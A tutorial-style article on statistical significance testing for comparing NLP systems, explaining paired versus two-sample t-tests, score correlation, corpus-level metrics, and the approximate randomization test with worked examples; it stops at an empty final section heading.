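# Approximate randomization tests and t-tests for comparing NLP systems

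## Comparing two systems on one test set

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually compare two systems by running both on the same test set and scoring the outputs. A test set is a collection of items, such as sentences to translate or questions to answer, with reference answers. Suppose system A scores 72% and system B scores 64%. A did better on those items, but it might not do better on other items of the same kind. Researchers usually check this with a significance test, which calculates how often a gap at least this large would occur if the two systems were equally good.

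Two significance tests are common in NLP. The paired t-test divides the average gap between the two systems' scores by an estimate of how much that average would vary from one test set to the next, then compares the result with a known probability curve, the t distribution. The approximate randomization test randomly swaps the two systems' outputs, item by item, many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original.

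Many papers have used no significance test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the 2017 papers of the ACL conference. Only 63 of the 180 experimental papers reported a significance test, and 21 of them did not name it. The t-test appeared 17 times and randomization or permutation tests (two names for the same family) four times. In the journal TACL the order was reversed, with five uses of randomization or permutation tests and two of the t-test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that error bars were still largely missing from question-and-answer evaluations of large language models.

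### How a gap can arise by chance

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. If a model has an even chance of being right on a question picked at random, its total over 100 questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$, so chance alone often produces a gap of two questions. This holds even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, because the totals still depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the test set.

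Miller treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of items. The score on the test set is then an estimate of the average score over that population, which is the quantity of interest. The population is hypothetical, since few people who build test sets choose their items by random sampling. But without some assumption of this kind, we can't use a score on 500 questions to infer how a system would do on any others.

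A comparison may concern only the 500 test items. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the fixed set is what matters. Most NLP comparisons are meant to apply to new items.

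Language models add another source of chance, since many of them give different answers when someone puts the same question to them twice. Wang splits the variance of a model's score on a random item into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]] + \mathrm{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$$

Here $x$ is the item and $\epsilon$ is the randomness in the answer. The first term on the right is data noise. Items differ in difficulty, so a different draw of items would give a different average. The second term is prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to one item. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only adding more items reduces the effect of data noise on the final score.

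### The vocabulary of testing

An *item* is one unit of the test set that both systems process, such as a sentence or a block of sentences. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a software toolkit for these tests, lets the user group sentences into blocks and score each block as a unit, but Zhu, Mak and colleagues, who developed it, warn that block size affects the p-value. The *score difference* on item $i$, written $d_i$, is A's score minus B's score. The *test statistic* is the number that the test evaluates, here usually the mean of the $d_i$.

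In a simple example, systems A and B answer the same 100 questions and get one point for each correct answer. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 24. Only A is right on 12, and only B is right on 4. A therefore scores 72% and B scores 64%. A's score minus B's is +1 on 12 questions, −1 on 4 and 0 on the other 84, so the mean difference is 0.08.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test is used to discredit, roughly that there is no difference between the systems. Dror and colleagues write it as $\delta(X) \leq 0$, where $\delta(X)$ is the gap between the systems on dataset $X$. They must mean that A has no expected advantage on items like those in $X$, since we can see whether the gap on $X$ itself is above zero without a test.

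The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. In the example, the 84 ties favour neither system. If the systems are equally good, each of the other 16 items is like a fair coin toss between A and B. The chance that A wins 12 or more of them is 2,517 in 65,536, or 3.8%. This is the *one-sided* p-value, which counts only results in A's favour. The *two-sided* p-value also counts results just as lopsided in B's favour, and is 7.7%.

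A researcher calls the difference *significant* if the p-value falls below a threshold, the *significance level* $\alpha$, often 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that $\alpha$ is part of the study's design and should stay fixed whatever the data look like, while the p-value is computed from the data. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test should also be fixed in advance. At the 5% level, the difference in the example is significant on a one-sided test but not on a two-sided one. A researcher who waits to see which system is ahead, and then runs the one-sided test in that direction, roughly doubles the actual rate of false alarms.

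Such a false alarm, a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, is called a *false positive*, or Type I error. The opposite mistake is a *missed difference*, or Type II error. If a test misses a real difference with probability $\beta$, its *power* is $1 - \beta$. Power can be low even when one system is much better. With 16 disagreements, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires one system to win at least 13. If A wins three disagreements out of four in the long run, it will win 13 or more of the 16 only about 40% of the time. Power increases with more items, a larger true difference, or a looser $\alpha$.

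Dror and colleagues give the standard rule for choosing between tests, which is to prefer the most powerful test among those that keep the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$. The false-positive rate comes first because a test can look powerful simply by rejecting the null hypothesis too often.

### What a p-value is not

What a researcher wants to know is how likely it is that the new system is better. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, an early study of these tests in NLP, sets that question beside the one that a test can handle:

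- P(new technique is better | test set results)
- P(test set results at least this skewed in its favour | new technique is no different)

The vertical bar means "given". The p-value is the second quantity, and Yeh calls it a proxy for the first, but the two can differ greatly. If 100 of 1,000 new systems are truly better than their baselines and the other 900 are no different, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 80 of the better systems and 45 of the others. So 45 of the 125 results significant at the 5% level, or 36%, would be false. That percentage depends on the share of new systems that are truly better, which we can't learn from the test results of a single comparison.

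People very often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that this and related errors are widespread and persistent, even among people with advanced statistical training.

A small p-value does not imply a large improvement. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), stating the American Statistical Association's position in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, point out that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. Zhu and colleagues apply this to NLP. Two systems almost never perform exactly alike, so with a large enough test set nearly any pair will differ significantly, whether or not the difference matters. A large p-value is also weak evidence that two systems are the same, because the test set may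 have been too small to detect a difference.

Greenland and colleagues point out that calculating a p-value requires a set of assumptions, of which the null hypothesis is only one. This matters when choosing between tests, because any of those assumptions might be false when the p-value is small. A researcher who gets $p = 0.01$ from a test that assumes independent items may have found a better system, or the items may not be independent.

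### Item means and corpus-level metrics

In the example above, A's lead of 8 points equals the mean of the 100 score differences. The gap between two systems always equals the mean of their per-item differences when the metric, like accuracy, averages one score per item. Yeh shows that this also holds for recall, the share of the things to be found that a system finds, if each thing to be found counts as an item.

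Precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, is $R/(R+S)$, where $R$ is the number of correct answers and $S$ the number of spurious ones. It does not fit because the denominator depends on how many answers the system gives, and so varies from one system to the other. The F-score combines precision $b$ and recall $a$ as $2ab/(a+b)$, so it has the same problem. Such metrics are *corpus-level*, meaning that a single score is computed from counts summed over the whole test set.

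Averaging the scores of individual sentences gives a different result. Suppose the task is to find people's names, and the test set has two sentences, one with a single name and one with nine. Each system returns exactly as many names as there are to find, so its precision, recall and F-score are equal.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1: correct names, out of 1 | 1 (F = 1.00) | 0 (F = 0.00) |
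| Sentence 2: correct names, out of 9 | 3 (F = 0.33) | 6 (F = 0.67) |
| Mean of the two sentence F-scores | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pooled F-score, out of 10 names | 0.40 | 0.60 |

System A has the higher mean score, but system B has the higher pooled score. Both scores are correct, and the rankings differ because the mean weights each sentence equally while pooling weights each name equally.

BLEU, a long-standing metric for machine translation, scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference. It too is corpus-level in ordinary use. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, inspected 345 papers and found only one that averaged BLEU over sentences. They set out the difference in a simplified form that leaves out several of BLEU's refinements, such as its penalty for translations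 that are too short. If sentence $i$ of the output contains $w_i$ word sequences, of which $m_i$ match the reference, then

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w}\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i}, \qquad \text{sentence mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

with $w = \sum_i w_i$. The pooled score weights each sentence by its length. And the length in question is that of the system's own output, so A and B can give the same item different weights.

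The paired t-test needs a list of score differences whose mean is the gap between the systems, and a corpus-level metric doesn't provide one. Dror and colleagues counted the use of a t-test with a non-averaged metric as a mistake. Such metrics are common. In their survey, F-scores were the most common metric at ACL, appearing in 78 papers, ahead of accuracy in 67, and BLEU appeared in 26.

### Three kinds of dependence

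In discussions of these tests, "independence" can refer to the two systems, the test items or the training runs. A test that handles one of these kinds of dependence may fail badly with another.

*Between the two systems' scores on one item.* Some items are easy for nearly every system and others are hard, so the scores of A and B tend to rise and fall together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the score of system $m$ on item $i$ as

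$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the strength of the system, $\delta_i$ the easiness of the item for all systems alike, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ whatever is left over. Subtracting B's score from A's removes $\delta_i$. A test that ignores this link, as the two-sample t-test does, leaves the variation in $\delta_i$ in its estimate of the noise and so tends to miss real differences.

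Reading-comprehension tests often ask several questions about one passage, and Miller notes that some multilingual tests contain the same question in many languages. Such items are a problem for comparing two systems if their score differences are correlated. A passage that is equally hard for both systems largely cancels out when the scores are subtracted, but a passage on a subject that A handles better shifts the differences on all of its questions in A's favour. Yeh gives the example of five fair, independent coin tosses, which all land on a given side once in 32 tries. If the tosses tend to agree, this result becomes more common. A test that assumes independent items will therefore give too many false positives when their score differences are positively correlated, even if it pairs the two systems' scores.

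Most current systems learn from data, starting from random values determined by a number called the seed, and training the same system again with a new seed gives somewhat different results. Wang points out that a training seed affects many questions together, whereas the randomness in a model's answers acts separately on each question. Different runs may also share test items. In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly re-split one dataset into training and test portions, Dror and colleagues note that even the test portions are likely to overlap. A significance test on one trained copy of each system does not account for the variation between runs, and one that treats several runs on the same items as independent observations can produce too many false positives.

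## The two-sample and the paired t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two systems' mean scores by its standard error, which estimates how much that difference would vary between test sets. If the systems are equally good, the difference is rarely more than about two standard errors. When both systems are scored on the same test set, the two-sample and the paired t-test use the same difference but estimate its standard error in different ways, and the estimates can differ greatly.

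### The two formulas

Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the scores of systems A and B on item $i$, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their means, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the standard deviations of the item scores. The two-sample t-test compares two separate groups, which may differ in size. With $n_A$ scores in one group and $n_B$ in the other, Fradette, Keselman and colleagues (2003), in *Conventional And Robust Paired And Independent-Samples t Tests*, give the statistic as

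$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{s_p\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}}}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2+(n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}$$

The pooled variance $s_p^2$ is an average of the two groups' variances, weighted by group size. Pooling makes sense if both populations have the same variance. When each group contains $n$ scores, the formula reduces to

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/n}}$$

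The researcher compares this value with the t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom reflect how much data the variance estimate is based on, and they determine the shape of the distribution.

The paired t-test uses only the score differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, a study of tests for comparing search systems, point out that testing whether two systems have equal means on the same items is equivalent to testing whether the mean difference is zero. The statistic is

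$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2$$

with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

In the 100-question example from the previous section, A scores 72% and B scores 64%. The item scores have variances of 0.204 and 0.233, so the two-sample standard error is $\sqrt{0.436/100} = 0.066$. That gives $t = 0.08/0.066 = 1.21$ and a two-sided p-value of 0.23. The score differences have a variance of only 0.155, so the paired standard error is 0.039, $t$ is 2.03 and the p-value is 0.045. The difference is therefore just significant at the 5% level with the paired test, but not significant with the two-sample test.

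### What the tests assume

Both tests assume that the items are independent. The two-sample test also assumes that the two groups are independent of each other. *Using a Two-sample Test Comparing Means when Cases Are Paired*, a page on the teaching site Common Mistakes in Using Statistics, gives the example of a survey of married couples. The two-sample test is inappropriate for comparing husbands' scores with wives' because each husband's score is paired with his wife's. Scores from two systems that answer the same questions are paired in the same way. The paired test uses only the differences between paired scores, so it does not require the two groups to be independent or A's and B's scores to vary equally.

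Both tests also require the scores to have finite variance. Any score with a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, meets this condition.

The remaining assumption is that the mean would follow a close to normal distribution over many test sets. The item scores themselves don't have to be normal. If answers are marked right or wrong, for example, each $d_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, but far more combinations of wins and losses give a mean near the middle than an extreme one. By the central limit theorem, the mean of independent items with a finite variance approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, whatever the shape of the item scores. Its skewness (lopsidedness) shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the mean of 100 items has a tenth of the skewness of a single item. Wang treats the theorem as applicable above about 100 questions.

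That rule of thumb can mislead when most items are ties. In the example, only 16 of the 100 differences are non-zero, and the paired t-test gives a two-sided p-value of 4.5%, compared with 7.7% from the coin-toss calculation. Most of the discrepancy arises because the t-test approximates a discrete distribution with a continuous curve. The coin-toss calculation includes the full probability of a 12–4 split, while the area under the curve includes only about half of it. Adding 9,900 more ties would leave $t$ at about 2.0, so the approximation would be no more accurate with a test set of 10,000 items.

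At the 5% level, the paired t-test rejects a true null hypothesis 7.7% of the time when the systems disagree on 16 items, but only 3.5% of the time when they disagree on 15, where it needs a 12–3 split. These errors partly cancel across test sets, so the t-test doesn't necessarily give too many false positives overall. Still, the number of disagreements is a better guide than $n$ to whether the approximation is good.

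### What the t distribution corrects

If the researcher knew the true standard deviation of the differences, the ratio of the gap to its standard error would follow a normal distribution. In practice the researcher estimates the standard deviation from the same items as the gap. On a small test set the estimate will sometimes be much too low by chance, and then an ordinary gap gives a large $t$.

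Student (1908), in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, warned that with few observations this error could make judgements "altogether misleading", and worked out the curve that the ratio follows when the observations come from a normal population. This curve has heavier tails than the normal curve, so the threshold for significance is higher. For a two-sided paired test at the 5% level, the threshold is 2.26 with 10 items and 1.98 with 100, against 1.96 for the normal curve. Even if the differences were perfectly normal, using 1.96 would give false positives 8.2% of the time with 10 items and 5.3% of the time with 100.

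Much current work on language models uses the threshold from the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution. For example, the open-source collection of evaluations described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) offers both unpaired and paired comparisons, and multiplies the paired standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval. On a test set of several hundred questions, the choice of threshold makes almost no difference.

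The t distribution corrects only for the uncertainty from estimating the variance. Student assumed that the observations were normally distributed, but he expected that only an extreme departure from normality would cause serious error.

### The variance of a difference

The two standard errors differ because of the correlation between the systems' scores. Each difference deviates from its mean by

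$$d_i - \bar d = (a_i - \bar a) - (b_i - \bar b)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(d_i-\bar d)^2 = (a_i-\bar a)^2 + (b_i-\bar b)^2 - 2(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

Summing over the items and dividing by $n-1$ turns the first two terms on the right into the variances of A's and B's scores:

$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{(n-1)\,s_A s_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when A tends to do well on the items where B does well. In the 100-question example, $r$ is 0.65, and the last term subtracts 0.281 from the sum of 0.436.

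With equal group sizes, the two-sample test uses $s_A^2 + s_B^2$, which is this formula with $r$ set to zero. If $r$ is positive, the standard error comes out too large and $t$ too small. Yeh considers the case where both systems' scores have the same standard deviation $s$. The correct variance is then $2s^2(1-r)$, but the two-sample test uses $2s^2$, so it overstates the standard error by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r}$. To reach significance, the difference between the systems' mean scores must be larger by the same factor, or the test set must have $1/(1-r)$ times as many items.

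| Correlation $r$ | Standard error too large by a factor of | Items needed, relative to the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.27 | 1.6 times |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 2 times |
| 0.80 | 2.24 | 5 times |

The loss of power can be large. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 and the paired test would detect the true gap 80% of the time. On the same large test set, the two-sample test would detect it only 51% of the time. Its false-positive rate also falls, from 5% to about 0.6%, but this doesn't make up for the missed differences, because the researcher had already accepted a rate of 5%.

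If $r$ is negative, the two-sample standard error is too small, and the test gives too many false positives. At $r = -0.5$, a nominal 5% test on a large sample would reject a true null hypothesis 11% of the time. A negative $r$ could arise if two systems had opposite strengths, for example if one did well on short sentences and badly on long ones and the other did the reverse.

The paired test has half the degrees of freedom of the two-sample test, so its threshold is slightly higher. Fradette and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Vonesh that the paired test is more powerful when the correlation is 0.25 or more, and a 1997 study in which Zimmerman found it more powerful in one case at a correlation of only 0.1. The increase in the threshold shrinks as $n$ grows. With 10 items the threshold rises from 2.10 to 2.26, which a correlation of about 0.14 roughly offsets. With 100 items it rises from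 1.97 to 1.98, and a correlation of about 0.01 is enough. The loss of degrees of freedom is therefore no reason to avoid pairing on NLP test sets of ordinary size.

Zimmerman also found that a correlation of 0.1 seriously distorted the false-positive rate of the two-sample test. "Seriously" seems strong for large samples, where the formula gives a rate of 3.9% instead of 5%. But the distortion is easy to avoid, since anyone who has both systems' scores on each item can run the paired test on the differences.

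### How strongly systems' scores correlate

Student's paper contains an example of the gain from pairing. Ten patients each took two sleeping drugs, and the extra hours of sleep had standard deviations of 1.70 for one drug and 1.90 for the other. If the two sets of results had been uncorrelated, the differences between the drugs would have had a standard deviation of about 2.55. The actual figure was 1.17, which Student attributed to the drugs having similar effects on the same patient. These standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.79. A two-sample test on the data gives $t = 1.86$, below its threshold of 2.10, while the paired test gives $t = 4.06$.

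Yeh looked for the same pattern in NLP, using systems that find grammatical relations such as subjects, objects and modifiers. The test set contained 748 relations, and a system scored 1 for each relation it found and 0 for each it missed. Yeh first compared two quite different learners on ten subsets of the relations. Both were trained on the same data, but one worked from stored examples and the other learned transformation rules. The correlation between their scores was −0.05 on one subset and between 0.29 and 0.53 on the other nine, with a median of 0.38.

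Yeh then compared variants of the rule learner that differed in their starting conditions or in which overlapping part of the training data they used. All 40 comparisons gave a positive correlation. Three were between 0.20 and 0.30, 24 between 0.50 and 0.79, and 13 at 0.80 or above. The two-sample test is therefore least suitable for a very common kind of experiment, in which a researcher changes one detail of a system to see whether it helps.

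Two of Yeh's explanations would apply to almost any comparison: the systems are tested on the same items, and systems with the same training data will tend to lack the same examples. The measurements come from only one task and one test set, and the ten subsets all involve the same pair of learners, but much larger recent data are consistent with them. Wang derives a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of language models: on most tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's scores. If both models' scores vary equally, that means $2s^2(1-r) \approx s^2$, or $r \approx 0.5$. Wang's data cover only tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the rule may not hold for graded scores.

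On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired test. If each model answers every question many times and the researcher averages the scores, the paired threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. Miller explains that pairing and averaging work well together because subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the difficulty that both models share, and averaging reduces the randomness in each model's answers, which subtraction leaves in place.

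*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions between systems. It compares a paired design, in which people rate both systems' translations of the same texts, with an unpaired one, in which each system translates different texts. The variance of the difference in mean scores is higher in the unpaired design by $2/n$ times the covariance of the two systems' scores, which is the term that the two-sample test leaves out.

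| Dataset | Average extra variance without pairing | System pairs with extra variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, English–German | 128% | 100% |
| 2022, English–Russian | 181% | 100% |
| 2022, Chinese–English | 128% | 100% |
| 2023, English–Chinese | 16% | 98% |
| 2023, Japanese–English | 18% | 100% |
| 2024, Czech–Ukrainian | 56% | 100% |

An extra 128% means that an unpaired comparison needs 2.28 times as many ratings for the same precision. Unpaired comparisons need more ratings almost everywhere, but the size of the increase varies a great deal. If the two systems' scores have equal variance, the extremes of 16% and 181% correspond to correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.64. Both small increases come from 2023, when WMT used a different rating scheme from 2022. A noisier scheme would weaken the correlation, but the languages and systems also changed, so we can't determine the cause from these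 figures. The choice of design has mattered in practice, because WMT used unpaired designs for its human evaluations from 2020 to 2023.

Researchers can only do a paired test if they have the item scores, or at least the correlation $r$. Many reports give one mean and one standard error per model, which is only enough for the two-sample formula. Miller recommends publishing $r$ or the paired standard error whenever a report compares two models.

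### Yeh's recall example

In one of Yeh's comparisons, two methods looked for 103 modifier relations in the same test set.

| | Method II found it | Method II missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Method I found it | 19 | 28 |
| Method I missed it | 6 | 50 |

Method I found 47 of the 103 relations, a recall of 45.6%, and method II found 25, a recall of 24.3%. The difference in recall is $22/103 = 0.214$.

For the two-sample test, the variances of the item scores are 0.2505 and 0.1856. The standard error is

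$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2505+0.1856}{103}} = 0.0651$$

so $t = 0.214/0.0651 = 3.28$.

For the paired test, the score difference is +1 on 28 relations, −1 on 6 and 0 on the other 69. The squared differences add up to 34, and the variance is

$$s_d^2 = \frac{34 - 103\times 0.2136^2}{102} = 0.2873$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{0.2873/103} = 0.0528$ and $t = 4.04$. The correlation formula gives the same variance. Its last term is $2r \times 0.501 \times 0.431$, which is about 0.149 with the unrounded $r$ (0.35 to two decimals), and subtracting it from 0.436 leaves 0.287.

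The two-sided p-values are about 0.0012 for the two-sample test and 0.0001 for the paired test. Method I's lead is large enough to be significant under either test, but the choice of test could have mattered if the lead had been smaller. At these standard errors, a lead must be at least 12.8 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level under the two-sample test, and 10.5 under the paired test. Both calculations assume that the 103 relations are independent of one another.

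### Scores that are not means

Method I also returned 48 spurious relations, ones that were not in the reference answers, and method II returned 14. Precision is therefore 47/95 (49.5%) for method I and 25/39 (64.1%) for method II. Their F-scores are 47.5% and 35.2%, respectively.

No t-test applies directly to these gaps, because precision and F-score are computed over the whole corpus. The methods gave different numbers of answers, and most of method I's answers have no counterpart from method II, so there are no paired differences to average. A paired t-test on sentence F-scores would test a different quantity, as the example of people's names showed. Gao and colleagues state a similar limit for their own methods, which assume that a system's score is an average over inputs.

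Yeh tried a standard alternative for precision, a chi-squared test on the counts of correct and spurious answers, which gave a p-value between 10% and 20%. But that test assumes the two methods' counts of correct answers are independent, and the correlation of 0.35 in their recall shows they are not. An approximate randomization test, which doesn't assume independence or require the score to be a mean, gave a p-value below 4% for the same difference in precision.

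## The approximate randomization test, step by step

If two systems perform identically, swapping their outputs on any item would give a result just as likely as the real one. The approximate randomization test relies on this. The researcher needs only a program that recalculates the metric, not a formula for its standard error, so the test works for precision, F-score and BLEU as well as for accuracy.

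### The algorithm

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, set out the procedure for machine translation. It applies to any pair of systems with outputs for the same items:

1. Score both systems on the test set and record the size of the observed gap, $|S_A - S_B|$.
2. Go through the items one by one and swap A's output with B's with probability one half, as if by tossing a coin.
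3. Recompute the metric for the two shuffled sets of outputs and record the size of the gap between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $R$ shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles in which the gap is at least as large as the observed one. Call this number $c$.
6. Report $p = \dfrac{c+1}{R+1}$.

This version is two-sided because it uses only the size of the gap, not its direction. For a one-sided test of whether A is better, the researcher keeps the sign and counts only the shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as its observed lead.

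The test swaps outputs only within an item, so each shuffled set still contains one output per item. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) applies the same restriction to translations, so each set has one translation of every sentence. An unusually hard sentence therefore affects both sets, just as it affects both systems in a paired t-test.

When the metric is a mean of item scores, swapping the outputs on item $i$ turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$. Each shuffle therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each score difference, which is why the test is also called the sign-flip test. If the systems tie on an item, its difference stays zero.

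### An exact case by hand

With $n$ items there are $2^n$ ways to choose which ones to swap. If $n$ is small, a researcher can go through them all and get an exact p-value, with no random sampling. Suppose two systems each write five summaries, a judge gives every summary a mark out of 10, and the score differences are +4, +2, +1, +3 and −1. They add up to 9. Since the mean is just the total divided by five, we can work with totals. The 32 possible sign patterns give these:

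| Total of the five differences | ±11 | ±9 | ±7 | ±5 | ±3 | ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sign patterns | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The total is +9 or more only if every sign is plus or the only minus sign is on one of the two 1s. That gives three patterns, and reversing all the signs in each gives three more with totals of −9 or less. So 6 of the 32 patterns have a total at least as large in absolute value as the observed one, and the two-sided p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19.

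The paired t-test on the same data gives $t = 2.09$ with 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.10. As in the 100-question example, much of the disagreement comes from patterns whose totals exactly equal the observed total in size. Counting only half of the four such patterns here would give a randomization p-value of 4/32, or 0.125.

With five items, this test cannot produce a two-sided result that is significant at the 5% level. Even if A wins on all five, the observed pattern and its mirror image are 2 of the 32 possible patterns, so $p$ is at least 0.0625. With six items the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. Only items on which the systems differ count towards these minimums. In the 100-question example, where A alone was right on 12 questions and B alone on 4, the 84 ties drop out and the exact test gives 7.7%, the same as the coin-toss calculation.

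### Why the formula adds 1

The original labelling is one of the $2^n$ possible labellings, and it always reaches the observed gap. An exact test includes it, so the p-value can't be zero. With a large test set, a random sample of shuffles will almost never include it. The formula therefore adds it to both the count and the total, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/(R+1)$.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this gives the right false-positive rate. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed gap is one more random draw from the same distribution as the $R$ shuffled gaps. If there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among the $R+1$ gaps. The chance that $c$ or fewer shuffled gaps exceed it is therefore $(c+1)/(R+1)$.

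The simpler fraction $c/R$ is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that an exact test would give, so it looks like the natural choice. But a researcher who uses it as the p-value will get too many false positives, because it sometimes falls below $\alpha$ by luck when the exact value is above. Phipson and Smyth derive the actual false-positive rate:

$$\frac{\lfloor R\alpha \rfloor + 1}{R+1}$$

where $\lfloor R\alpha \rfloor$ is $R\alpha$ rounded down. At the 5% level this comes to 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000. The excess matters much more at the very strict thresholds that researchers use when they run many tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics, with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 of them would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for the number of tests could remove a zero.

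The formula gives p-values that are slightly too large when there are few possible arrangements, because the random shuffles may include the original arrangement, which the formula already counts. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, with 252 possible arrangements and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact calculation gives 0.0080. A paired test with 50 untied items has about $10^{15}$ arrangements, so the effect is negligible.

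Some statisticians object to the added 1. *Biased, as it should be*, a 2013 blog post, reports Pesarin and Salmaso's (2010) argument that the observed value shouldn't be counted with the shuffled values, because the two come from the same distribution only if the null hypothesis is true. The post still recommends the correction for practical work. A p-value is by definition calculated under the null hypothesis, so the objection doesn't affect the false-positive rate. If the systems really do differ, the added 1 only reduces power very slightly.

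Riezler and Maxwell's algorithm includes the added 1, but the one in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) omits it. The two formulas differ by at most $1/(R+1)$, so with 10,000 shuffles the choice is very unlikely to change the result of a single test at the 5% level.

### How many shuffles to run

Two runs of the test on the same data give slightly different p-values, because the shuffles are random. If $p$ is the exact value, $c$ follows a binomial distribution with $R$ trials, and $c/R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/R}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the coefficient of variation, which is the typical error as a fraction of the p-value:

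$$\mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pR}}$$

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, use this formula to choose $R$. For example, estimating a p-value of 0.05 with a typical error of 10% takes 1,901 shuffles.

| Shuffles | Typical error at p = 0.05 | Typical error at p = 0.01 | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
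| 1,000 | 14% | 31% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 9.9% | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 0.00001 |

These figures apply to a test that counts shuffles directly, whether one-sided or two-sided. Smucker and colleagues recommend putting half the two-sided p-value into the formula. That is right if you count shuffles in one direction and double the result, which makes the error about 1.4 times as large for small p-values.

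Ten thousand shuffles are enough for most comparisons. A researcher needs more when the p-value is close to the threshold. For example, a p-value of 0.048 from 1,000 shuffles has a standard error of 0.007, so the exact value could easily be above 0.05. With 100,000 shuffles, the standard error falls to 0.0007. When the metric is a mean, the extra shuffles take almost no time. In 2007, Smucker and colleagues' program ran 511,000 shuffles a second on a test set of 50 search topics.

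One of their examples compares two search systems from TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology. The systems had mean scores of 0.258 and 0.206. One system led by at least 0.052 in 691 of 100,000 shuffles, and the other did in 689, for a two-sided p-value of 0.0138. Their program would have taken about 70 years to try all $2^{50}$ shuffles.

Too few shuffles make the test less powerful, but they don't raise the false-positive rate if the formula includes the added 1. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, which only just reaches the 5% level. More shuffles bring the p-value closer to the exact one, but they can't make up for a small test set.

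### Exact p-values for large test sets

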